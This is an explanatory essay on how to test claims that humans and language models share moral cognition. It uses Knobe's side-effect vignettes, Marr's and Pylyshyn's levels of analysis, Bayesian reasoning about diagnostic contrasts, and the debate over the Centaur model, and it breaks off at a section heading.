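# Levels of analysis for claims that humans and language models share moral cognition

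## Four things that "the same moral cognition" can mean

Moral cognition is the mental work by which people judge right and wrong, blame and praise, intention and responsibility. Psychologists study it largely by giving people short invented cases and recording their answers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can respond to the same cases with the same kinds of judgment. When the answers agree, people and models may seem to share something deeper. "The same moral cognition" can mean that the answers agree, that they depend on the same features of a case, that similar steps lead to them, or that corresponding parts of a brain and a network carry out those steps. These are separate claims, and evidence that settles one may hardly bear on another.

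### How people and models come to give a verdict

Psychologists call a case of this kind a vignette. The researcher writes a few sentences in which someone does something, shows them to participants and asks a fixed yes-or-no question, such as whether the person acted intentionally. To test whether a detail matters, the researcher writes two versions that differ only in that detail, called a minimal pair, and randomly assigns each participant to one of them. If the two groups answer differently, the detail is probably why.

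A language model receives the vignette and the question as one stretch of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's list using the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state at the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher who wants a yes-or-no verdict can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or have the model generate an answer a few hundred times and count how often it gives each one. Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the final answer and becomes part of the input for it.

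So even the word "verdict" covers two slightly different things. An 82% "yes" rate among a hundred people combines the answers of separate minds, each of which may be quite sure, while the same rate across a hundred runs of a language model comes from one system.

### The side-effect asymmetry

One pair of vignettes separates the four claims well because it is short and has a large effect on people. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits and also affect the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment, only about profit, and the company goes ahead. The program harms the environment in one story and helps it in the other.

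Of the people who read the harm story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the help story, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Yet the chairman's state of mind is the same in both stories, since he foresees the effect and is indifferent to it. If "intentionally" simply described his state of mind, the two percentages should be close.

Knobe then tried a military version on 42 other people to check whether the result depended on the corporate setting. A lieutenant orders a squad up a hill, knowing that the move will take the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire (or, in the other version, out of it), and caring only about the hill. In the harm version, 77% called the effect intentional, compared with 30% in the help version. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave an average of 4.8 for blame for the bad effects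 and 1.4 for praise for the good ones. The more praise or blame participants gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional (a correlation of .53).

The stories are not quite minimal pairs, a small flaw that probably matters more for models than for people. In one version, the vice-president says that the program will raise profits "but" also harm the environment, and in the other, "and" also help it. In the military story, the sergeant's reply opens with "But" only when the soldiers are heading into danger.

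### What it would take to match people on this one effect

A verdict match is the least demanding of the four. The model only has to label the harm intentional about four times in five and the help intentional about one time in four, which a two-row lookup table could do.

A factor match requires the same features of a case to change people's answers and the model's by similar amounts. In Knobe's first experiment, the switch from help to harm moved people's answers by 59 percentage points, and in the second by 47. A model with a factor match would shift by about as much for the same reason, the badness of the effect. It would also respond as people do when a researcher changes whether the chairman foresaw the effect or how much he cared about it. The original pair of cases cannot establish this, because the harm case also has "but" where the help case has "and". That difference probably would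 not move people by 59 points, but it might have a large effect on a model trained on vast amounts of text in which "but" often introduces bad news. Researchers could test this by swapping the conjunctions.

A process match requires that humans and models get from case to answer through corresponding steps and representations. The first difficulty is that nobody has settled what the human steps are. Knobe suggested that the asymmetry in praise and blame may underlie the asymmetry in people's use of "intentionally". On that account, a reader judges the side effect bad and blames the chairman, and the blame influences whether the reader counts the act as intentional. Other philosophers hold that respondents know the chairman did not intend the harm and use the word to express disapproval. In *The Knobe Effect*, Feltz divides the explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional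 action and those that do not.

*The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”* (2026), a conference abstract in the second family, should worry anyone who studies language models. It reports a search of a large corpus of American English in which "intentionally" occurs 7,511 times. Most of the contexts involve wrongs such as violence, deception and theft, and fewer than 10% are positive. The most frequent adjective after the word is "misleading". One hypothesis in the abstract is that this pattern of use primes speakers to find "intentionally harmed" natural and "intentionally helped" odd, so they agree with the first and resist the second. This explanation of people's judgments is far from secure, because the corpus would look the same if the ordinary concept of intention had a moral slant and people therefore wrote "intentionally" mostly about bad deeds. But a language model learns from this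 kind of text, so it could reach its verdicts through word association whether or not people do.

A mechanism match concerns the parts that carry out the steps. Suppose some group of neurons in the brain registers how bad the outcome is, and disrupting it makes the asymmetry disappear. A mechanism match would need a part of the network, perhaps a pattern in the hidden states of certain layers, that relates similarly to the other parts and whose disruption also makes the asymmetry disappear. Researchers look for such patterns with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from hidden states, and with activation patching, which copies internal activity from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

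### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

These distinctions adapt older ones from cognitive science, the best known of which come from the vision researcher David Marr. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book, explains them with a supermarket cash register. The top level, called computational, describes what the machine does and why. It does addition because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, splitting them into two piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Those four conditions define addition. The middle level describes how the machine represents numbers and which algorithm it applies to them, for instance adding decimal digits from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the hardware, whether gears or transistors.

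Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who studied when a computer program counts as an explanation of thought, distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, which is the set of basic operations a system can perform without breaking them into smaller steps. His standard example is arithmetic. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, he points out that computers reach the same sums as schoolchildren but use binary codes and shift operations that no child learns.

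The four levels line up with these schemes roughly as follows.

| Level | What has to agree | In Marr's terms | In Pylyshyn's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict match | Answers to the same cases | The "what" half of the computational level | Weak equivalence, on the tested cases |
| Factor match | Features that move the answers, and by how much | A fuller description of the same "what" | Weak equivalence, with some reason to expect it on new cases |
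| Process match | Steps and representations | Representation and algorithm | Strong equivalence, if the basic operations agree too |
| Mechanism match | Causal roles of the parts | Hardware implementation | Outside both |

The fit is loosest in the top row. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) equate weak equivalence with agreement at Marr's computational level. That shorthand is common, but Marr's top level also has to explain why a function is the right one for the job, not just record its inputs and outputs. In *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, Shagrir argues that the "why" is itself explanatory because it shows that the computed function suits the task. Marr left the notion vague, and Shagrir and Bechtel complain in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that philosophers have since read it in radically different ways.

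The missing "why" is a serious gap for moral judgment. People may judge intentions in order to decide whom to punish, whom to trust, or what the chairman will do next. What is a model's verdict for? *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the objective that developers train the model on, which is initially to predict the next token of a text. The paper shows that this objective can affect tasks where it should be irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. A person who can count to 30 has no such trouble with 29. Developers go on to train chat models in other ways, such as with human ratings, so next-token prediction is not the only objective.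 Still, a model and a person could agree on every vignette while solving different problems, and by Marr's full standard they would then already differ at the top level.

The boundaries between the lower levels are also unclear. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), listed four levels, including a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, since nobody wrote the algorithm down and it exists only as weights. A single criticism can also belong to two levels at once. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) consider the criticism that a network trained to play the Atari game Breakout doesn't really know what a ball is. This could mean that its objective, a high score, never required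 it to learn about objects, or that this type of network is bad at representing them. The criticism that a chatbot doesn't really understand intention has the same two readings, and each would need different evidence to answer.

The levels do help researchers decide what kind of evidence to collect. Ku and colleagues assign comparisons with the training objective and with ideal solutions to the computational level, error patterns and similarity judgments to the algorithmic level, and probing and patching to the implementation level.

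### Why a match at one level does not carry down to the next

Two different procedures can add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. One keeps a running total and adds each number in turn. The other multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result. Both give the same answer for every *n* (5,050 when *n* = 100), but for *n* = 100 the first performs 99 additions, while the second performs one addition, one multiplication and one division. No list of inputs and outputs, however long, is enough to determine which procedure a machine is running. Knowing how the answer depends on *n* doesn't help either, because it depends on *n* in exactly the same way in both. The procedures can be told apart only by how they run, since the first takes longer as *n* grows, passes through intermediate totals, and makes different kinds of errors.

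Two different procedures can also give the same answers about the chairman. One might rate how bad the side effect is, work out how much blame the chairman deserves, and output "yes" if the blame is high enough. The other might check how often English puts "intentionally" in front of the verb and output "yes" if the pairing is common. Both give "yes" for harming and "no" for helping. Unlike the two sums, these procedures give different answers in some cases. If the program will help a disease spread, the first should give "yes" and the second "no". But Knobe's two stories contain no such case, so a researcher who used only those stories would see a perfect match either way.

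Marr found in his own work on vision that agreement about what a system computes can leave open how it computes it. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for stereo vision, the matching of the images from the two eyes, based on the same computational theory. Evidence from human perception convinced them that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm and not the first.

In an example from Pylyshyn, an unknown box emits electrical pulses, and an observer finds a reliable rule in them: a double pulse comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order flips. A model that predicts this would be easy to build. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, and the rule is "i before e except after c". The regularity comes from English spelling, not from how the box works, so it would disappear if the box transmitted German words, with no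 change to the wiring. A moral asymmetry in a model's answers could likewise be a regularity of the text that the model learned from. The same could be true of people's answers, since people also learn the word "intentionally" from other speakers.

A process match does not guarantee a verdict match either. Two people may go through identical steps and still disagree about the chairman because one of them cares more about forests.

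### Whether different hardware can run the same process

A functionalist, who thinks a mental process is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, can accept all of this and still deny that the last step down matters. The same process can run on many kinds of hardware, a thesis philosophers call multiple realizability. Marr's example is a child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying a digit when necessary, and who may well be using the same algorithm as a cash register. He also mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe without losing. If wooden parts can run the algorithm, a language model's lack of neurons is no objection to a process match. That seems right, but someone still has to show that the model runs the same process.

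Some philosophers doubt that anyone could show a process match from behavior alone, without looking at the hardware. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a paper on how evidence bears on computer models of thought, argues that no available evidence can favor one such model over its rivals unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state. Marr's stereo work counts against the strongest version of this view, since behavioral evidence did rule out an algorithm. The doubt is more serious when a comparison relies on a linking assumption, a stated rule that maps a measurement of the model onto a human measure, because behavior alone may not show that the rule is true. For example, a rule might map the number of tokens in a reasoning trace onto seconds of response time.

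Linguists are having much the same argument. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to critics who say that a match at the computational level supports no conclusion about the levels below. One critic, Resnik, imagines aliens who learn human language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect the insides of their heads to correspond to ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald answer that different systems under the same demands often converge on similar representations, and that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a shark.

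The second answer is a good defense of studying language models, but it doesn't support the claim that they share our moral cognition. The first answer would support it if convergence happened, which Futrell and Mahowald grant must be shown case by case. The usual reason to expect convergence is that a hard task has few workable solutions. Producing fluent language is hard, but many unrelated procedures could correctly answer two yes-or-no questions about a chairman.

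A further question is how coarse a description of a "process" may be. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of the book *Computation and Cognition*, adopts two warnings from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on human problem solving. If the steps are too big, the description is superficial because most of the processing happens inside a single step. If they are too small, each looks arbitrary because the description no longer shows the plan that explains it. Pylyshyn's own rule is that a basic step must contain no further representations. Any evidence of an intermediate state inside a step, such as what people report while thinking aloud, shows that the step is not basic. He admits that a theorist can use the rule to show that a step must be broken down further, but never to show that it is basic.

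Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers. They call it "hard" equivalence instead and use "strong" for a new level, finer than comparing outputs and coarser than comparing algorithms. Elsewhere, "strong" usually keeps Pylyshyn's meaning. Two systems are strongly equivalent in the new sense to the extent that both show seven features of working on a problem: trying and revising, returning to the problem over time, tolerating uncertainty, responding to the material, deciding which problems are worth pursuing, answering to other people, and being changed by the work. By this standard, even Centaur, a model fine-tuned on millions of human choices, is at most weakly equivalent to people.

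It is sensible to want a middle grade, but this one fits a mathematician's year of work or a painter's studies much better than a response to a vignette. Someone who stops in a park to answer a question about a chairman makes no drafts and doesn't return to the problem the next week, so most of the seven features would be absent in both the person and the model, leaving nothing to compare. The grade might suit slow moral deliberation about a divorce or a dying parent, which vignette studies rarely examine.

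For quick verdicts, the explanation at issue has to set the level of detail at which we compare processes. "Takes in the story, then answers" is too coarse, because it is true of both chairman procedures, so a process match at that level is uninformative. A description of the arithmetic inside each layer is too fine, because it fits no human. "Rates the harm, assigns blame, then applies the word" is specific enough to be false of the word-association procedure, but it leaves open whether neurons or transistors do the rating.

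## Stating the claim and choosing tests that could refute it

An experiment could refute a claim as specific as "rates the harm, assigns blame, then applies the word," but few researchers who study morality in language models make claims this specific. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' moral abilities. All but one collected verdicts, and 52 compared models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of experts or crowd workers. Only 23 examined how models weigh the morally relevant features of a case. Verdicts are enough to show that models and humans reach the same verdicts, but researchers who want to claim more have to plan for it from the start.

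### Six things to settle before running the model

Suppose someone suspects that a chatbot judges Knobe's chairman in the same way as people do. The preparation goes roughly in this order.

1. Name the level, the people and the model. "AI shares our concept of intention" names none of them. "This release of this model, answering without a reasoning trace, judges side effects by the same steps as English-speaking adults in the United States" names all three, and it is clearly a claim about a process match.
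2. Write down the human theory at that level. Here it could be the blame account, on which readers call the side effect intentional because they blame the chairman for it. The claim about the model is only as secure as this disputed theory.
3. List the rival explanations. The model may recall Knobe's published results. It may have learned a pattern in verdicts, such as which verbs tend to follow "intentionally". Or it may have an answer-format bias, such as a preference for "yes" or for whichever option comes first.
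4. State the linking assumption. The usual one is that the share of "yes" answers over many runs corresponds to the share of people who say yes.
5. Find a diagnostic contrast, a comparison on which the human theory and its rivals predict different results.
6. Decide what would count against the claim, and write it down before seeing any answers. For instance: "If the model says no where most people say yes, in at least three of our four question formats, the claim is false."

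Finding the contrast is usually the hardest part. Knobe's stories can't provide it, but the story about helping a disease spread can. A companion story, in which the program harms a parasite, tests the reverse case.

| The program will... | Blame account | Word association |
|---|---|---|
| harm the environment | Intentional | Intentional |
| help the environment | Not intentional | Not intentional |
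| help a disease spread | Intentional | Not intentional |
| harm a deadly parasite | Not intentional | Intentional |

These stories also address some of the other rival explanations. A model can't recall human percentages for an unpublished story, and a fixed preference for "yes" would produce "yes" in all four rows. But a model that had learned the rule "bad side effects count as intentional" would give the same four answers as the blame account without assigning any blame. To distinguish these two explanations, the researcher needs another story, perhaps one in which kidnappers force the chairman to approve the harmful program. The effect would be just as bad, but he would deserve less blame for it.

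People have to answer the new stories as well. If most people say that the chairman did not intentionally help the disease, their answers count against the blame account, and a model that gives the opposite answer would match the account's prediction but not people's judgments.

### Linking assumptions and the four stages

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, divide this kind of work into four stages. Researchers first adapt the human task so a model can do it. They then specify a linking assumption, which the paper calls a "linking hypothesis". Third, they compare the model's results with human data, focusing mainly on the conditions that distinguish between theories. These three stages can show that one model behaves like people, which Shah and colleagues regard as a proof of possibility at most. In the fourth stage, researchers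 repeat the comparison with other models, or with altered versions of the same one, to find out which features of a model the match depends on.

The paper's running example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the shape that completes a grid. To give it to a text-only model, Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes with digits that stood for their type, size and color. The digits arguably preserve the relations between the shapes, though someone could object that they also spare the model some of the visual perception the test requires. Moral vignettes are already text, so the first stage is easier for them. The fourth stage could be very informative. A researcher could train two small models, one on ordinary text and one on text in which "intentionally" appears equally often with good and bad deeds. If only the model trained on ordinary text showed Knobe's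 asymmetry, word association would be the likely source.

Shah and colleagues describe four common linking assumptions.

With *prompting*, researchers give the model the text that participants read and treat its answers as they would a participant's. This is the most direct method, but the answers can change with small changes in wording, and some models tend to answer "yes" or write an explanation when they should choose an option.

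*Surprisal* measures how unexpected a token is, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In bits, a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Researchers commonly assume that higher surprisal corresponds to longer human response times, and surprisal does predict some graded effects in how people process sentences. It would be a poor choice for the chairman case because, although "intentionally harmed" might well have a lower surprisal than "intentionally helped", word association predicts the same difference.

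*Similarity* treats distances between a model's internal representations as a stand-in for how similar or typical people find things. A researcher might check whether the chairman's act lies closer to deliberate wrongs than to accidents. The result can depend on the choice of layer and distance measure, and developers of commercial models often don't give access to the hidden states.

*Process-trace linking* covers rules like the one that maps token counts to response times. It assumes that the written steps are related to how the model reached its answer, which may be false.

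A match under one of these assumptions can weaken or disappear under another. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend using several where possible, just as psychologists measure both errors and response times. This is good advice as long as the assumptions don't share a weakness, but some do. For example, prompting and surprisal would both favor a model that had memorized the study.

### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

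Recall and learned verdict patterns are both forms of the facsimile problem, in which a model may convincingly imitate moral judgment without anything like the understanding that the judgment is supposed to express. Haas and colleagues addressed this problem in *Nature* in February 2026, and coauthor Joshua May, a philosopher, explained the argument to his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026). Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model can have moral performance without moral competence, much as a student with a stolen answer key can get full marks without understanding the subject.

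The group wants tests to be adversarial, with questions that are new to the model and whose expected answers are hard to guess. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a very tangled family tree. The group also wants tests to add and remove details in each question, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, so adding the party should change the answer, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. Adversarial questions mainly expose imitation. Varying the details can also provide evidence of competence, because a model that responds to the party and ignores the day is doing some of what competence requires.

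Models do seem to perform differently on new questions. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that models did better than non-expert people on standard vignettes, but several models did worse than people on new scenarios that buried the moral features among other details.

But competence is different from shared cognition, and the two are easy to confuse. A model could respond to all the right considerations by steps that no human uses. It could also fail to match people because it is more competent than they are. As May points out, psychologists designed many of the standard moral tests to expose human biases and errors. Some philosophers think the side-effect asymmetry is a mistake. If they are right, a model with a process match would show the asymmetry and a fully competent model would not.

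### How far a result should move belief

Bayes' rule shows why a diagnostic contrast is worth so much more than another replication. All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher starts with a probability of 0.2 that the model and people share a process. She runs Knobe's two stories and finds the familiar asymmetry. If the process is shared, she would expect that result with a probability of 0.9. But a model that recalled the study or associated words would probably produce it too, so she puts its probability at 0.75 if the process is not shared. Her new probability is

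(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.18 / 0.78 ≈ 0.23.

The replication has barely moved her. She then runs the disease and parasite stories, where she expects human-like answers with a probability of 0.8 if the process is shared and only 0.2 if it is not. The model gives human-like answers, and her probability becomes

(0.231 × 0.8) / (0.231 × 0.8 + 0.769 × 0.2) ≈ 0.55.

If the model had failed, it would have dropped to about 0.07.

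The ratio between the two expectations determines how much each result should raise her confidence. It is 1.2 for the replication and 4 for the contrast. Without the contrast, she would need nine successful replications to go from 0.2 to about the same level of confidence (0.56), assuming each is independent evidence. The replications probably aren't independent, because a model that has learned from the psychology literature could reproduce all nine for the same reason.

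The most worrying number is the 0.2 in the contrast, the chance that a model with some other process would pass anyway. Nobody knows how often that happens, and researchers who favor the claim will be tempted to set it low. If it is really 0.5, passing the contrast raises her confidence in the claim only to 0.32.

The two kinds of evidence can give very different results, as a study of shopping decisions shows. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models against a theory of how context affects what people buy. According to the theory, a shopper sees jam as a luxury in an organic farm store and as a staple in a convenience store. A shopper who sees it as a luxury gives more weight to quality and less to price, and so is more likely to choose the fancy jar.

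Every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat than when it suggested a practical purchase, and the average model did so more than twice as often. This result alone would suggest a human-like effect. But under the theory, the shift should come from lower sensitivity to price and higher sensitivity to quality, so the team varied price and quality separately in the ten models that allowed the analysis. Both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, about the 25% expected if the direction of each change were random.

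### Centaur, a claim read at the wrong level

Centaur is probably the best-known case of a strong result at one level from which readers may draw a conclusion about another. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, covering about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened to that participant so far. Only the participants' responses counted toward the training score, so the training rewarded Centaur for predicting what people chose, regardless of how it did so.

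It predicted the choices of participants held back from training better than specialized cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments that the team compared. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, against 0.56 for those models, which means that it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialized models. It also did well when the team changed the cover story of an experiment, added a third option to a gambling task, or tested it on tasks unlike those in its training, including moral decisions.

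These results support a verdict match across an unusually wide range of tasks, but the wording used to describe them often suggests more. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and the published version toned this down. The published paper leaves translating Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, but still calls it a "foundation model of human cognition". Pirolli thinks the approach leads to a unified model of behavior, not of cognition.

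Liu and Ding (2025) present the best-known challenge in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*. For the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the participants' choices, or replaced the instructions with a rule to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading rule, and on two tasks when given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues instead.

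The result from the bare sequences of choices is the most damaging for a process claim. A list of key presses doesn't describe the task, so a model given only that list has no task to reason about. It can still use habits, since people tend to repeat or alternate their choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu find that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such dependencies. Centaur does worse than the specialized models on some tasks once they remove the history of choices. Using these habits to predict choices is legitimate because people really have them, but most of the experiments were about something else, such as how people learn from rewards.

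The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what the participant did, and the rest of the transcript still showed the participant pressing keys other than J. A careful human reader guessing that participant's next key would also ignore a rule the participant was plainly not following, so a good predictor of behavior would not output J every time. Centaur's failure to do so would count against a claim that it follows instructions as participants do, but the experiment doesn't show whether Centaur failed to understand the rule or discounted it.

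Other critics directly attack the inference from a good fit to a shared process. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a machine's output by the theory that explains the same output in people. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning from rewards, without training them on it. The models came close to Centaur's fit, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. In the Bayesian example, this raises the probability of a good fit when the process is not shared, so Centaur's fit on that task is weaker evidence of a shared process. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of human cognition. Science (2025) reported that critics had found Centaur recalling far more digits than people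 can and responding at superhuman speeds.

Binz and colleagues did not respond to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's work (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*), but their original paper on Centaur partly answers them. Musslick (2025) distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice, which can rely on their earlier choices, and producing a whole sequence of choices unaided. Binz and colleagues ran the second, harder kind of test in three experiments by feeding Centaur's own choices back to it. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the uncertain machine about as much as they did. A model that only continued streaks of key presses would be unlikely to do this. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that he thinks the broader research program is still viable, because Liu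 and Ding tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with its full input. He also thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof onto those who claim more than prediction.

The paper's demonstration of how Centaur can be used fits this more modest reading. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked another language model to suggest a strategy, turned the suggestion into a short formula, and used Centaur to find choices that were predictable but that the formula missed. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that combined the experts' reliability with the majority opinion predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The formula, rather than Centaur, then states the process claim, and a psychologist can read it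 and try to refute it.

### When a divergence counts as a refutation

Agreement never proves a shared process, but it can be evidence for one. Passing a good diagnostic contrast raised the imaginary researcher's confidence from 0.23 to 0.55. Divergence doesn't necessarily refute a shared process, though Shah and colleagues come close to saying it does when they call close behavioral fit "necessary but not sufficient" for a good explanation.

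The part about divergence needs more care, because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the claim. Haas and colleagues describe models that gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the researchers asked for a short open reply or offered multiple choices. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg found that biases in how earlier researchers had presented the options confounded the results of those researchers' moral judgment tasks. If a chatbot writes that the chairman harmed the environment on purpose but then picks "B. No" from a list, the way the options were presented may explain the contradiction.

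The Bayesian example can include this. Suppose there is a 30% chance, again invented, that the question format makes any model fail the disease and parasite stories, regardless of its process. A failure then has a probability of 0.44 if the process is shared and 0.86 if it is not. A failure therefore lowers the researcher's belief from 0.23 to 0.13, whereas a failure on a test without this fault would lower it to 0.07. A pass still raises it to 0.55, because the fault can't cause a pass. So when the format is more likely to hide a match than to create a false one, agreement can be the more trustworthy result, which reverses the rule.

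A divergence can also be real but concern the wrong level, since a difference in verdicts doesn't refute the claim that humans and models use the same process. Sometimes the divergence is from a theory of human choice rather than from human responses. Sun and colleagues compared their models with such a theory's predictions, and they note that their conclusion depends on the theory being right about people.

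The digit recall that critics found in Centaur avoids most of these problems. People can't repeat very long strings of digits in any format, and a theory of human memory has to explain that limit. For moral vignettes, the nearest equivalent is a difference between humans and models that persists when both answer reworded questions, questions with the options reversed, and open-ended questions.

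## Testing whether verdicts match

Researchers usually test for a verdict match by giving a model an experiment that people have already done and comparing the answers. This takes few resources, and researchers have now used it on several hundred human experiments. The match can look excellent or poor, depending on which features of the answers they compare and whether they reword the cases.

### Running a human experiment on a model

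The researcher copies the vignettes, questions and answer scale from the original study into a prompt. Each run starts a fresh conversation and counts as one participant. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) replicated eight studies this way, usually with 100 runs for each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b. Before the prompt, they instructed the model to reply with a number and no explanation. In some studies, people had judged several vignettes in a row, so the prompt for each new vignette included the earlier ones and the model's answers to them.

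Small choices at this stage, such as the temperature setting and how to handle unusable replies, can affect the result. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Almeida and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from the default of 1 to 1.2 because its answers hardly varied. In a study about deception, Llama 2 always wrote long passages instead of choosing an option, and Claude 2.1 did so 73% of the time, so the team left both out of that comparison. The team kept Gemini Pro, which gave usable answers 67% of the time. Keeping it could bias the result if most of its unusable answers came from the hardest cases.

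The researcher can then compare the model with people in four respects. *Direction* is whether people and the model give the higher rating to the same version of a story. *Effect size* is how much higher that rating is than the other version's. *Spread* is how much the answers to a single story vary between people or between runs of the model. *Item correlation* is how closely the model's ratings rise and fall with people's from story to story, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

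These comparisons need a human benchmark, because two groups of people never agree perfectly. Researchers can split the human participants into random halves and correlate the halves' average answers. A half-sample is noisier than the full one, so they correct the result upward with the formula 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which turns a correlation of .90 between halves into .95. A stricter method is to recruit new people, who may differ from the original participants in ways that two halves of one sample do not.

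### A high correlation with the wrong effect

Suppose people and a model rate, from 0 to 10, how much someone is to blame for causing damage, either carelessly or deliberately. The average ratings below are invented.

| Damage | People, careless | People, deliberate | Model, careless | Model, deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken vase | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Dented car | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Ruined crop | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
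| Burned barn | 5 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

The model gets the direction right for every kind of damage and ranks the four in the same order as people do. Across the eight pairs of averages, its correlation with people's judgments is .93. Someone who saw only that number would conclude that the model judges blame much as people do.

Suppose that acting deliberately rather than carelessly adds 2 points of blame in people's ratings and 6 in the model's. Suppose also that ratings of any one story have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2 for people and 0.5 for the model. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between the two versions' average ratings by the standard deviation, so it is 2/2 = 1 for people and 6/0.5 = 12 for the model. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read the careless version will assign more blame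 than a random person who read the deliberate version about one time in four. With the model's ratings, this would practically never happen.

The correlation misses all this because it ignores scale, and it would still be .93 if someone multiplied every one of the model's ratings by ten. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, compare effect sizes with Lin's concordance coefficient instead, which also falls when the two sets of numbers differ in average or variance. It is twice the covariance, divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the averages. For the table, this gives

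(2 × 3.5) / (1.5 + 9.5 + 0) ≈ .64.

Even this number reflects only the averages in the table, so researchers have to report the spread separately.

Real differences between people and models can be just as large. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave people and two old GPT-3.5 models a set of dilemmas about sacrificing someone for a greater benefit. People were more willing to sacrifice someone at a distance, such as by diverting a trolley, than in person, such as by pushing someone off a footbridge. Both models showed a difference in the same direction, but the effect size (*d*) was 0.69 in people, 2.23 in one model and 12.11 in the other.

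In another comparison, Grizzard and colleagues had 940 people and two OpenAI models rate 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The human averages took 57 different values, whereas one model used only nine and the other 16, so the models could give identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

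### The side-effect asymmetry in four models

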